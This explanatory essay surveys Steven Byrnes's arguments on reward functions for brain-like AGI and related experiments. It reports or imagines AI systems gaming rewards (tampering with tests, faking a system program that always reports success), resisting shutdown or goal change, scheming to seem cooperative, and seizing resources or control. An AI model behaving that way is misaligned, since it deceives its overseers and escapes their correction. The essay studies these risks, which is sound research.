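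A reader of Byrnes's early work objected that this arrangement seems to depend on the learner not being too clever. A much stronger learner could trick a simple reward source into giving it more reward, or could prevent further changes to its goals. Byrnes agreed completely. He expects that, without careful effort, the learner would eventually be able to undermine the steering and would keep whatever values it had by then.

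He suggested two possible defences, though he wasn't confident in either. The steering part could be more complex than a brainstem. It could include AIs that are weaker than the learner but run faster and in many copies, with tools for inspecting the learner's thoughts. Alternatively, engineers could try to give the learner, from the start, a desire not to undermine its own correction. But as the learner's understanding of the world changes, an idea like "accepting correction" might come to mean something different to it.

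An agent that refuses to wirehead may still be unsafe. Pope said that Turner's robot would probably still want control of the button, so that nobody could use it to change the robot's values.

### Shaping desires too little or too much

Byrnes's 2025 essay treats these dangers as two ends of one scale. A brain-like agent has one learning process that improves its world model and plans, and another that changes its desires to fit the reward function. The longer the second process runs, the more closely the desires fit. If the reward function contains errors, the second process can shape desires too much, fitting them so closely that the agent comes to want whatever those errors reward.

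An obvious remedy is to stop changing the agent's desires at some point while letting it keep learning facts. In *Plan for mediocre alignment*, Byrnes proposed finding the pattern of activity that represents a concept such as "human flourishing", manually giving it a very high value, and preventing any other desire from becoming as strong. The agent might also stop the changes itself, as the agent that avoided B did.

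The brain seems to do something similar in particular cases. If the thought of a spider reliably sets off a racing heart, the reaction confirms the prediction that caused it. The fear may then persist even after someone has seen thousands of harmless garden spiders. Byrnes thinks human social drives also depend on pausing some updates and not others.

Stopping training early would not be enough. In ordinary statistics, it can help because a model tends to learn the true pattern before the accidental details of its data. Byrnes doubts that an agent would similarly learn good desires first. To learn either "don't be misleading" or "don't get caught being misleading", the agent has to keep track of what another person believes, but the second lesson is more closely tied to something it can observe, whether the person gets annoyed. He therefore expects the agent to learn the second, worse lesson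 first.

Stopping the updates also creates problems, which Byrnes groups under shaping desires too little. One is that the result depends on what the agent wanted when the updates stopped, and this may come down to the order of its training or even chance. An agent that maximises a known reward function is, by contrast, at least somewhat predictable.

Byrnes considers the other problem more serious. Most of what people want from an AGI involves vague concepts like flourishing or helpfulness, and a concept is a bundle of associations that shifts as the agent learns. In a new situation, those associations may conflict. For example, it is unclear whether talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith would be helpful. A person can think it over and keep consulting their own innate reactions. "Flourishing" is close to a synonym for "good", so people use their whole moral sense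 to judge what counts as flourishing. An AGI with different innate reactions would have only the associations, and it may not even have the right ones. Byrnes raised this last problem when he proposed the plan, asking how engineers would know that the activity they had found meant "human flourishing" and not "person saying the words 'human flourishing'".

One commenter thought this too gloomy, because language models like Claude already reason sensibly about unusual moral cases, using intuitions they picked up in training. Byrnes had anticipated a version of this point, arguing that human writing is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so strange hypothetical cases are not really new to these models, whereas the future may be as unfamiliar to them as our world would be to an ancient Egyptian. Language models do reason sensibly about such cases, but they have absorbed a huge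 amount of human moral judgement, and a brain-like AGI that learned from scratch might have much less of it.

The essay also distinguishes goal misgeneralization, in which an agent's desires go wrong because nothing updates them, from specification gaming, in which updates make the desires worse. Reducing one risk may increase the other, and Byrnes says he has no elegant solution. He has also become more pessimistic since 2023 about installing a desire by hand.

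### Does one desire take over?

Shard theory and Byrnes's account both suggest that an agent has many learned desires. This mixture might not last, because an agent that can modify itself might make one desire permanently dominant.

An agent has much more reason to protect a desire about the distant future from change than a desire about its present conduct, such as a wish not to lie today. Byrnes imagines a man leading a disarmament project because he desperately wants to prevent nuclear war. The man refuses a drug that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is, because the project would fail without his motivation. Almost any goal about the future gives an agent the same reason to protect that goal, and also to weaken desires that get in its way.

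Byrnes warns against assuming that an agent will inevitably try to keep its desires from changing. It can have other desires that lead it to accept some changes or even seek them out. Many people are glad that their desires have changed over the decades and say they have become wiser. As Byrnes notes, a cynic would reply that they had no choice and are making the best of it. People can't easily freeze their desires, so we don't know how many would if they could.

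In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes debates himself about an agent that wants to increase pleasure in the world but also wants to respect society's norms. His pessimistic side expects the desire to increase pleasure to win eventually. The agent would never have to break a norm, because it could let the norms drift little by little until they permitted what it wanted. His optimistic side replies that this assumes the desire to respect norms is short-sighted. An agent that cared about norms could notice that it was gradually manipulating people, and dislike that too.

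The optimist adds that an extremely weak desire has no effect and an extremely strong one overwhelms everything else, so at some strength in between, the desire and the others should all matter. Such a balance can exist at one moment, but it might not survive the agent's own changes to itself, and the workable range of strengths might be very narrow. Byrnes concludes that one desire taking over is a possible failure in practice, but not inevitable in principle.

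Alternatively, the mixture of desires may be less varied than it seems. *Broad picture of human values* accepts shards but proposes that a single standard, roughly human flourishing, underlies them and stays the same across lifetimes and cultures. Reflection would then reconcile a person's desires without any of them overriding the others. The essay calls this picture speculative, and even if it is right about humans, an AGI's desires might not share that standard.

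### How reliable steering is in people

Some innate steering is very reliable. For example, nearly every child learns a language. Byrnes thinks this requires a hardwired circuit that marks speech sounds as important and a learner that works out what they mean. But language is mainly a skill, so this is better evidence that innate signals can direct learning than that they can install a particular goal.

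Sexual attraction is closer to what an engineer would need, because it becomes strong only at puberty, after a person has spent more than a decade building a world model. A fairly simple signal still becomes linked to the right concepts in that model, and most people end up strongly attracted to other people. This suggests that a drive can take hold in a mind that is already complicated. But the target is only approximate, since pictures on a screen can trigger the same desire.

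Contraception and hunger strikes are possible objections to the claim that innate drives keep control of behavior. Contraception is weak evidence about steering within a lifetime, because the drives themselves still work. A hunger strike is more relevant, because the prisoner's hunger still makes food attractive but other desires outweigh it. If Byrnes is right that those desires also come from innate drives, the reward function as a whole still controls behavior. Even so, an engineer could not rely on one added drive, however strong, to determine what an AGI does.

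Avoiding drugs is the clearest case of people choosing not to pursue what their own reward function would reward. It is common and requires only ordinary foresight.

There are two reasons to be careful about applying this to AGI. First, evolution had hundreds of millions of years to adjust drives and learners to each other, while engineers can't keep experimenting with an AGI powerful enough for one failure to be fatal. They might be able to copy the brain's solution instead, but they would have to understand it first. Second, people can't rewrite their own brains, so human history doesn't show how well innate drives would keep steering a learner that can rewrite itself. Byrnes doesn't think humans and animals provide strong evidence either way about whether a designer could reliably install a chosen goal.

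### What AI models learn from exploiting their rewards

Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play a video game called CoinRun, rewarding it for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin, as *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts. This is the red door example in a working program. The agent was a simple model-free learner, so the experiment shows that learned behaviour can differ from what the reward was given for, but not that a planner with its own goal would behave the same way.

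More recent experiments use language models that learn to cheat, for example by tampering with the tests meant to check their code. Researchers want to know whether a model rewarded for this learns only some tricks, acquires a desire for reward, or becomes worse in general. All three would produce the same cheating in training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) makes this point about several rival predictions of what powerful AIs will want, each of which rests on the fact that an AI with the predicted motive would do well in training. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, distinguishes "fitness-seekers", which want reward or something close to it, from "schemers", which behave well to gain power for some other goal, and "kludges", which have a collection of narrower aims that happened to work.

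*Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* (2025) describes several models trained to imitate more than a thousand examples of harmless cheating on short tasks such as writing poems. The models then cheated in new settings and preferred less knowledgeable graders. GPT-4.1 also fantasised about setting up a dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down. But these models learned by imitation, not from rewards, and a model that imitates cheating may also pick up the character of someone who cheats.

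Two studies from 2026 used reinforcement learning and found a weaker effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four openly available models on programming problems with loopholes. In one version, they told the models about the loopholes but asked them not to exploit any. All four models learned to cheat under most settings, but other misbehaviour varied widely. In another version, they first trained the models on roughly 70,000 invented documents describing the loopholes. Two runs of the same small model then misbehaved 65% and 39% of the time in a test of whether a model would frame a colleague, and two runs of a larger one did so 25% and 15% of the time. Training on the documents had already made two of the four models misbehave more before any reinforcement learning, so rewards were not the only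 cause.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and let two models discover the loopholes themselves. One model often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. It also replaced a basic system program with a fake that always reported success, which defeated tests the researchers had thought were safe. Both models cheated more in unfamiliar programming tasks and in a chess test as well. Yet they showed almost no other misbehaviour, even when the researchers repeatedly told one of them during training that cheating was evil, hoping it would come to see itself as bad.

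Yudelson and Ivanov think their models mostly learned a set of tricks. In a maze task, a model could look for the file that computed its reward. It exploited the file the few times it found it, but it often didn't look. A model with a strong desire for reward should have searched harder. The researchers acknowledge that longer or better training might have produced such a desire. Nearly all of their tasks involved programming.

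Højmark and colleagues tested for a desire for reward more directly. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy learned that the automatic grader rewards one style of code while the company's leaders prefer another, and the second copy learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is how often the first copy uses the first style minus how often the second copy does. If those rates are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leaders instead of the grader would have a negative gap.

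The team applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run focused on capabilities, with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued, while the influence of other authorities changed much less. In another test, the model had promised not to use a forbidden tool that it needed to finish a task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The measure also gave sensible results on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat. Its gap on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points after that training.

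These results are evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model care more about what its grader rewards, at least when developers train it mainly for capability. They don't directly refute Turner, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and they didn't offer their models a choice between reward and a completed task. Turner has also pointed out that most "reward hacking" is finding unintended ways to pass a test, not taking over the reward signal. An Anthropic experiment led a model through increasingly serious kinds of cheating, and the model rewrote its own reward function in well under 1% of trials.

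Turner now considers a desire for reward more likely than he did in 2022, partly because a language model has already read about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. Training can therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Children, by contrast, come to love people and activities long before they hear that the brain has a reward system. A brain-like AGI that learned from scratch would probably also form its first desires before it learned about reward, unlike one that began by reading the internet.

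## Whether the obvious reward functions are dangerous

A brain-like AGI that learned from scratch would get its first desires from the reward function its programmers wrote. Hawkins sees little danger because he plans to copy only the neocortex, which he thinks has no drives of its own. In his view, greed and the will to survive come from the old brain.

Hawkins also considers the fear that a machine could pursue a harmful goal and refuse to stop. He thinks this is unlikely because the machine would have to ignore every instruction after its first, which nobody would design it to do. It would also have to control most of the world's communications, production and transport, or people could stop it. He expects engineers to build in safeguards, much as they build cars that brake automatically before a collision.

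But Hawkins does want machines that get things done. He imagines robots building a settlement on Mars, and remarks that nobody would want to find them lying in the sun all day. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes replies that such machines need a source of motivation, so it hardly matters whether a cortex alone is safe, and that Hawkins says little about how to design that source.

Byrnes also argues that a machine could ignore instructions even if nobody designed it to. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot wants only to fetch coffee. The robot sees its owner coming to ask for tea instead. It predicts that if it hears the request, it will start wanting to fetch tea, and the coffee will never arrive. That is a bad result by its current desires, so it switches off its microphone. Very different goals give an agent the same reasons to stay switched on, keep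 its goals and gain resources, a pattern researchers call "instrumental convergence".

This answers half of Hawkins's argument. The other half still holds for any machine that can't outmanoeuvre the people around it, such as a coffee robot that its owner can unplug. Hawkins and Byrnes therefore disagree partly about how capable machines will become.

### Three kinds of drive

Byrnes sorts the possible contents of an AGI's Steering Subsystem into three categories, one of which is whatever an AGI needs to become intelligent at all. His main candidate is curiosity, which has helped reinforcement learning programs master games they otherwise couldn't. He suspects that an AGI would need this drive only at the start. Later, when trying to invent a better solar cell, for example, it would look for new information because doing so had worked before. Curiosity alone might lead nowhere useful, since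 a new AGI could spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds. An AGI may therefore also need a drive to pay attention to people, speech and technology, like the brainstem mechanism that seems to direct newborns' attention towards faces.

Another category contains all other human drives, such as hunger, disgust, awe and the social drives behind love, guilt and a sense of fairness. Byrnes argues that intelligence doesn't require the social ones. His main evidence is high-functioning sociopaths, a couple of whom he has known well. They can make elaborate plans and correctly answer questions about what is honourable, but honour doesn't motivate them. He adds that autistic people, people with schizophrenia, and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala, all have general intelligence and differ greatly in their social drives.

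These cases show that intelligence can develop despite large differences in social drives, but not that it can develop without any. Byrnes grants that sociopaths probably have some social drives, since they are more interested in manipulating people than toys. One of his readers argued that in every example we have, a deep understanding of other people comes mixed with empathy and moral awareness, so it isn't obvious that engineers could produce one without the other.

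Byrnes discusses the difference between understanding people and caring about them in *Foom & Doom 2*. Suppose you see a man queue for a few minutes and then get ice cream. You have learned what he wanted and how to get ice cream. If you like ice cream, you may join the queue, but nothing you have learned makes you care whether he gets any. Most people would also feel something about him, such as pity if he looked sad, and Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives. Hunters and soldiers work out what their targets are thinking in order to kill them. These examples show that someone can understand another mind on a particular occasion without sympathising with it. It is harder to tell from human cases whether a mind could learn to understand people in depth without ever sympathising with anyone.

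The last category is drives with no precedent in any animal, such as a drive to raise a company's bank balance or to invent a better solar cell. It also includes a drive to do whatever a supervisor wants, though nobody knows how to write a reward function for that.

Byrnes expects developers to combine the drives that intelligence requires with new ones of their own, and to leave sympathy and other human drives for later. Researchers get jobs, grants and publications for making AI more capable. Nobody knows how the brain's circuits for sympathy work, and an AGI could function without them. But rewarding an AI for increasing a bank balance is an obvious idea and easy to code. Byrnes is sure that any machine learning researcher who had to build a money-making AI with reinforcement learning would put the balance in the reward function.

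He thinks this would work for a while. An agent that isn't very clever can raise the balance only by doing roughly what its owners intended. A cleverer one could take out a loan, which raises the balance without making anyone richer, or hack into the bank's website. The developers could therefore learn little from early success about what the agent would do later.

Using a bank balance as the reward is also an example of a more general mistake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix things people want for their own sake with things they believe will help them get those. A company's owner may want money to pay staff or to retire, but an agent that values only the balance has no reason to spend any of it except to make more.

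Byrnes's forecast of what developers will do does not fully match their published plans. For example, LeCun's list of possible drives includes pleasure in human company, although he doesn't explain how to program it. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes credits LeCun, Hawkins, and Silver and Sutton with having proposals at all, because he thinks most researchers in their fields have none. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning would devote a few paragraphs to what the reward should be and the rest to how to maximise it.

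### Punishing lies

Those few paragraphs matter because a small change to the reward can completely change what an agent learns. Byrnes's example is AlphaZero, which gets +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing. If a programmer swapped the two signs, the same program would become superhumanly good at losing.

A reward for good conduct is much harder to write. Suppose the programmers want an honest agent, so they try to subtract reward whenever it lies. Their code can do this only when something detects the lie, so in practice it penalizes the agent for getting caught.

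Suppose an agent that maximises reward gains 5 from every lie, loses 20 each time it gets caught, and gets 0 for honesty. If it gets caught half the time, a lie is worth 5 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 on average, so the agent is honest. If it learns to hide its lies so well that it gets caught only one time in ten, a lie is worth 5 − 0.1 × 20 = +3. The programmers could raise the penalty to 60, which lowers the value of a lie to −1. But once the agent gets caught only one time in twenty, the value rises to +2.

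Byrnes calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on what an agent does and what results, not on what it is thinking. He says this describes almost every reward function in the literature, including those for language models. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he argues that all behaviourist reward functions will eventually lead to AI that pretends to be cooperative while looking for an opportunity to do something terrible, such as seizing power.

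The numbers above rest on the assumption that the agent wants reward, but learners often come to want something else. A child whose parents punish lies may grow up to dislike lying, even when nobody would find out. Byrnes's conclusion therefore depends on his expectation, described earlier, that an agent would learn "don't get caught" more readily than "don't lie". He was less confident in his earlier and much longer *Self-dialogue* on the subject, which he opens by admitting that the question had long confused him.

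A reward that also depended on the agent's thoughts might avoid the problem, but not automatically. One reader asked whether the same argument applied to any imperfect measure of what an agent is thinking, since the agent could learn to get around the measure too. Byrnes agreed that it applies to at least some such rewards.

### The argument that planners will be ruthless

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), Byrnes extended the argument from lying to behaviour in general. Unless someone invents a way to prevent it, he expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be a ruthless sociopath, meaning that it would lie, cheat or steal whenever this was useful to it and wouldn't care whether anyone lived or died.

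He starts from the fact that impressive achievements need an explanation. If an AI started an innovative company and ran it for years, it would have taken a long series of actions that it could not have found by chance, so something about its algorithm must explain how it found them.

Byrnes then claims that only two explanations work in practice. One is that the AI imitates people. Engineers train it to predict what a skilled human would do, and it does that. The other, which he calls consequentialism (not the ethical theory), is that the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that would fulfil them. Reinforcement learning and planning both work this way, and brain-like AGI would use both.

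Next, he argues that imitation can't produce superintelligence. Humans went from the Stone Age to a $100 trillion global economy with much the same brains and no outside training data. He thinks an AI that relied on imitation could never get that far beyond what people had already written. Superintelligence would therefore have to come from consequentialism, either in a new kind of AI or in language models modified to depend on it.

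Consequentialism leads to ruthlessness because a search for the best way to achieve an objective ignores whatever the objective leaves out. For example, "it's good if the human is happy" becomes "make it as likely as possible that the human is happy", which an AI could do by forcibly drugging the human. Programmers would have to do something extra to rule out such plans. Evolution did this for people by giving them social drives, but nobody knows how to do it for an AI. Byrnes concludes that an ASI would be ruthless unless someone solved this problem first.

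His main evidence is "specification gaming", in which a program meets its objective in a way its designers didn't intend. In one case, a graduate student used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a program for playing five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. It learned to request moves so far away that its opponent crashed, which counted as a win. Another program, which played Tetris, paused the game forever to avoid losing.

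There are many such cases, and they are good evidence that optimisation exploits loopholes. They are weaker evidence that an agent would be ruthless towards people, because these programs had no model of people. To reach that conclusion, Byrnes also needs the point about Ahmed, that an agent can learn all about people without coming to care about them.

Byrnes's claim about imitation is more controversial. A reader suggested that a model might learn to invent things by imitating people. People pursue goals too, but social drives keep most of them from being ruthless, so a good enough imitator might acquire both their inventiveness and their restraint.

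Byrnes answered with a thought experiment. Millions of language models are sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years, and the world is then opened to see whether they have developed new sciences and technologies, as humans did. The models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would accumulate. Byrnes thinks the only method that would keep working is to select ideas by their consequences. Over the centuries, what the models learned this way would dilute what they had learned from people.

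He doesn't think current models could do this at all. He thinks they can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics), but they can't imitate how Joe learns, at least not well enough to apply it to a subject that isn't in their training data. The reader replied that this is a failure to imitate people, so it doesn't show that imitation itself is limited. The reader added that smart adults who could remember only the past hour might still invent a great deal if they took notes obsessively, and they would still have their social drives. The reader suspected that language models with more reinforcement learning and some kind of memory could succeed in the sealed world, but that developers would probably make them ruthless by accident.

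Nobody has evidence about the dilution that Byrnes predicts. Scientists have spent centuries selecting ideas by whether they work, and this has not made them ruthless. Byrnes could reply that each new generation of scientists is born with social drives, whereas the models would have only the values they picked up from human text, and nothing to renew them.

### Why current models seem nice

Many researchers who work with language models think predictions like Byrnes's don't fit what they see. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* came about because the interviewer used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and was surprised that it had become so capable while staying friendly and willing to accept correction. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* describes the resulting culture clash, in which one side accuses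 the other of theorising without looking at the evidence, and the other replies that future AI won't necessarily resemble present AI.

*Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (Byrnes, 2026) compares two camps. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect continued progress to lead directly to a scheming superintelligence because nobody knows how to avoid one. The other camp is most people who study language models. Some of them are very worried about scheming, but they tend to blame careless programmers, bad actors or a race between companies, and they worry at least as much about dangers such as AI-assisted bioterrorism or dictatorship. Byrnes criticizes both camps but agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that, without a breakthrough in alignment, careful thought about superintelligence gives good reasons to expect it to be ruthless.

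Byrnes says, admitting that he is caricaturing, that the larger and less pessimistic of the two camps puts the chance of human extinction from AI at between 5% and 50%. His own camp thinks even a 50% chance of survival is far too optimistic.

*Foom & Doom 2* gives Byrnes's fullest explanation of why current models behave well. He thinks it's implausible that their niceness is just a front. When people are nice in the text that a model learns from, they usually aren't planning a betrayal, so a model that imitates them usually isn't either. Byrnes uses pie charts to show how further training changes a model's behaviour, and the same effect can be shown with invented percentages. Suppose that after pretraining, 50% of a model's behaviour is niceness that would last, 5% is niceness that would turn into betrayal if the opportunity arose, and 45% is grumpy or incoherent. Developers then reward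 answers that people like, which removes nearly all the grumpy and incoherent behaviour. But the two kinds of niceness look the same to the people rating them, so their ratio stays at ten to one and their shares rise to about 90% and 9%.

Training on tasks with an automated check is different because it rewards success by any means. Byrnes expects it to increase the share of models' niceness that wouldn't last, making them gradually less trustworthy. He bases this partly on theory and partly on users' reports that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than older ones. The experiments described earlier gave mixed results. In the training run that Højmark and colleagues studied, a model came to care more about its grader, but Yudelson and Ivanov's models learned to cheat on tests without becoming much worse in other ways.

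*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to study when training favours reasoning about how to get reward. It hypothesises that more diverse training tasks make this more likely, plausibly because working out what earns reward helps with every task, unlike a habit suited to only one. In the model, enough diversity can make reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare before training. This supports Byrnes's worry about more reinforcement learning, although the result comes from a toy model.

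Imitation can also go wrong. In a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi on the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, the AI researcher Owain Evans described a model trained on innocent-looking details such as a person's favourite soup and composer. The details matched Adolf Hitler, and after training the model began identifying as him. A thorough safety check of the training data would have found nothing wrong. Evans also discussed the possibility that good behaviour spreads in a similar way. If it does, developers could influence a model's whole character through what it reads, without relying entirely on the reward function.

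A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* gave reinforcement learning more credit than Byrnes does for the good behaviour of language models. On this view, pretraining supplies many ways of behaving, and later rewards select the good ones. These rewards can be much more detailed than a bank balance, because developers can write out principles and have another language model judge how well an answer follows them.

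### Better rewards, corrections and outside pressure

None of this would help with an agent that learned without imitating people. Byrnes notes that several organisations are trying to build such agents, including Silver's company Ineffable Intelligence, Sutton's Oak Lab, LeCun's AMI Labs, and Astera, where Byrnes works. His *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (July 2026) answers common objections to his view of these agents. He considers the project terrifying but not certain to fail, and compares it to space travel, which involves strapping people to a thousand tons of explosive fuel but can be worth doing if engineers understand the dangers. He still wants researchers to stop making these systems more powerful until someone has a much better plan for making them friendly.

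One objection is that a superintelligent AI would understand what its programmers had intended. Byrnes replies that the learning algorithm increases reward as the code defines it, whatever the programmers intended. He borrows an example from Scott Alexander in which aliens tell us that they created us and meant us to eat our children, and offer to correct the mistake in our genes. We would fight them even though we understood what they had intended.

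Another is that weak AIs will misbehave before strong ones do, so developers will have time to fix the problem. Byrnes accepts for the sake of argument that developers will see the bad behaviour, but not that they will know how to fix it. They could easily stop the tic-tac-toe program from requesting distant moves, but that would block one exploit without giving the program better intentions. Researchers have roughly always dealt with such programs this way. Byrnes points out that researchers have had ruthless agents to study for decades and still can't make a kind one. But for most of that time, nobody needed a game-playing program to be kind, so the problem may remain unsolved partly because researchers haven't tried hard to solve it.

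Byrnes also hears many suggestions for a safe reward function. Some are simple measurements, such as how often a supervisor presses an "approve" button. He recommends putting "ruthlessly maximize" in front of these. An agent that ruthlessly maximised button presses might kidnap the supervisor's children. Other suggestions, such as rewarding "cooperation" or "flourishing", are too vague to program or even to criticise.

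A third suggestion is to use a trained model as the judge. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* proposed that developers would soon be able to ask a language model whether an outcome was good or bad and use its answers as an adequate stand-in for human values. The essay claimed only that this would provide a function worth caring about, not that it would make an AI care about those values.

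Byrnes objects to such a judge for the same reason he objects to a frozen network in LeCun's design: a powerful agent would look for whatever the judge overrates. When researchers search for the image that an image classifier rates most highly, they get bizarre patterns instead of an ordinary picture. If you paid a resourceful person for years to get high scores from a language model, she would probably become an expert at tricking it. Developers could penalise plans unlike anything in the judge's training data. But this would also rule out original ideas, which are the main reason for building such an agent, so Byrnes expects developers to weaken the penalty until the problem returns.

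This is a serious problem for a judge that never changes. If developers kept retraining the judge on the agent's latest tricks, the result would depend on whether they could find the tricks as fast as the agent invented them.

Other critics think Byrnes pays too much attention to the reward. He wrote that a person can learn to drive in about a week, whereas teaching an AI to drive took dozens of experts 15 years and $5 billion. Commenters replied that the person already has years of experience of the world, and drives on roads that engineers have spent a century adapting to human abilities. Many early drivers did things that would now seem insane. A new immigrant who speaks no English or Welsh can't pass the British theory test, whatever their innate drives. These examples concern how fast people learn, but they also suggest that an agent's behaviour depends on its experience and what its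 surroundings allow.

Byrnes thinks laws and markets would keep even a callous AGI in line at first, since companies and customers would stop dealing with one that cheated them. Companies would make a lot of money from such agents. But people care whether a partner is really kind or only acts kind when it benefits, because circumstances can change. He expects AGIs to become so numerous and capable that they could run the world without humans. They would then no longer benefit from cooperating with people, and only AGIs that cared about people would continue to do so.

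Humans may have become kind partly because kind groups outcompeted callous ones. Byrnes argues that competition can't favour kind AGIs in the same way unless someone first builds one. Evolution found a reward function for kindness by trying an enormous number of brains. By one estimate he cites, this took about as much computation as training GPT-5 a quadrillion times. Developers can test different values for a few settings in a reward function, but he thinks they are so far from the right design that every version would produce a ruthless agent. He adds that callous AGIs might cooperate well enough without kindness, since they could make enforceable contracts, be copies of one AGI, or merge.

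His argument about laws is convincing if AGIs become able to manage without people. It is less convincing for the period before then, when laws could slow the process or require evidence that an AGI's good behaviour would last. The two camps disagree partly about how long that period would be.

### Dividing ten hours between two drives

Another proposed remedy is to give an agent several drives and keep any one of them from taking over. In a reply to a reader, Byrnes suggested doing this with diminishing returns, so that the more an agent has satisfied a drive, the less reward it gets for satisfying it further.

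Suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between raising a company's bank balance and raising its customer ratings. It spends *x* hours on the balance and *y* hours on the ratings, and each result is proportional to the time spent. With a linear reward of 3*x* + 2*y*, every hour on the balance adds 3 to the reward, compared with 2 for an hour on the ratings, so the agent spends all ten hours on the balance.

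A logarithmic reward, 3 ln *x* + 2 ln *y*, has diminishing returns. It is highest when a little more time would add the same reward on either task, which means 3/*x* = 2/*y*. Since *x* + *y* = 10, the agent spends six hours on the balance and four on the ratings.

| Hours on balance | Hours on ratings | Linear reward | Logarithmic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 30 | −∞ |
| 9 | 1 | 29 | 6.59 |
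| 6 | 4 | 26 | 8.15 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 8.05 |

The logarithmic reward is also less sensitive to small errors in the weights. If the weights were 2.1 and 2, the linear agent would still spend all its time on the balance, while the logarithmic agent would spend about 5.1 hours on the balance and 4.9 on the ratings. So if programmers knew how to write a drive for real concern about people, diminishing returns could stop a slightly stronger drive from crowding it out.

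But neither drive in this example involves caring about people, and dividing time between them doesn't change that. Byrnes makes the same point about the paperclip thought experiment, arguing that an AGI that wanted a mixture of paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be just as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips.

Balance doesn't remove loopholes either. Suppose the agent discovers that it can fake ratings ten times as fast as it can earn them. The second part of its reward becomes 2 ln(10*y*), which equals 2 ln *y* + 4.6. The best division of time is still six hours on the first part and four on the second, but the agent now gets 4.6 more reward if it spends those four hours faking ratings instead of earning them.

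The agent could always increase its reward by gaining more working time. If it doubled its working time by copying itself onto a second computer, it would spend 12 hours on the balance and 8 on the ratings, and its reward would rise by 5 ln 2, or about 3.5. Doubling again would add another 3.5. Programmers could cap the reward so that the agent gained nothing from growing past the cap, but it would still have a reason to stop anyone from taking away what it had.

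## Copying human social drives into an AI

Balancing an agent's drives helps only if one of them makes it care about people, and nobody knows how to write such a drive. Humans evolved several such drives, and Byrnes has spent years on a proposal to find the innate circuits behind human kindness and put a version of them into an AI's reward function, leaving out the circuits behind cruelty.

A precedent for this idea is *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016), in which Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay argued that human values have three sources: values we share with other mammals, human intelligence, and thousands of years of cultural history. If so, researchers could study the mammalian part, such as the emotions behind parental care and play, without first settling the rest of ethics.

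### Two routes to a safe AGI

*Two paths forward* (2022, revised 2026) compares this proposal with a rival approach that Byrnes calls "controlled AGI". In that approach, the designers decide exactly what the AGI should try to do, such as invent a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects, or help its supervisor with whatever the supervisor asks. They then try to give it that goal through rewards or by inspecting and editing its thoughts. Byrnes's plan to attach a high value to the concept of "human flourishing" is an example of this approach.

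The designers of a "social-instinct AGI" would not know in detail what goals it would end up with. They would trust it because they knew its goals came from drives like the ones that sometimes make people altruistic.

The routes can be combined. Designers might use control methods while debugging a social-instinct AGI, or give some social instincts to an AGI built to invent solar cells, as a safeguard. Byrnes recommends research on both routes, but by July 2026 he had become much more pessimistic about control. There are plenty of kind people, but nature has no example of a mind whose designer chose its goals. He argues that sufficiently human-like AGIs can bring about a good future if humans can, and that if humans can't, humanity is in trouble whatever it builds.

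Byrnes accepts that human history would be a reliable guide only to an AGI that was within the human range in every respect. An AGI would not grow up in a human body, might have ten times as many neurons as a person, and would have an incomplete copy of human drives. To predict the morals of an AGI outside the human range, researchers would need to know how drives and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, and he says no one has yet written the textbook on that. He doesn't expect intelligence to compensate for missing drives. The mathematician Emmy Noether was brilliant and, as far as he can tell, good, but he has a very low opinion of the equally brilliant physicist William Shockley.

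### How a circuit could detect someone else's feelings

You might feel sorry for a friend who phones to say she has lost her job. If an innate drive causes that feeling, hardwired circuits must somehow react to a thought about unemployment, a concept that isn't built into them. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) is Byrnes's attempt to explain how.

The process starts with crude detectors in the brainstem for human faces, voices and ways of walking. These turn on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). A Thought Assessor learns which thoughts tend to accompany the signal and can later turn it on without the detectors, so thinking about someone has some of the effect of seeing them.

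The flag indicates that the current thought is about a person, but not how that person feels. Byrnes thinks the brain works this out by reusing what it has learned about its own feelings. The cortex has a model of the body's internal state, which normally has to match the signals coming from the body. While the two match, Thought Assessors learn which patterns in the model go with pleasure, pain or a racing heart.

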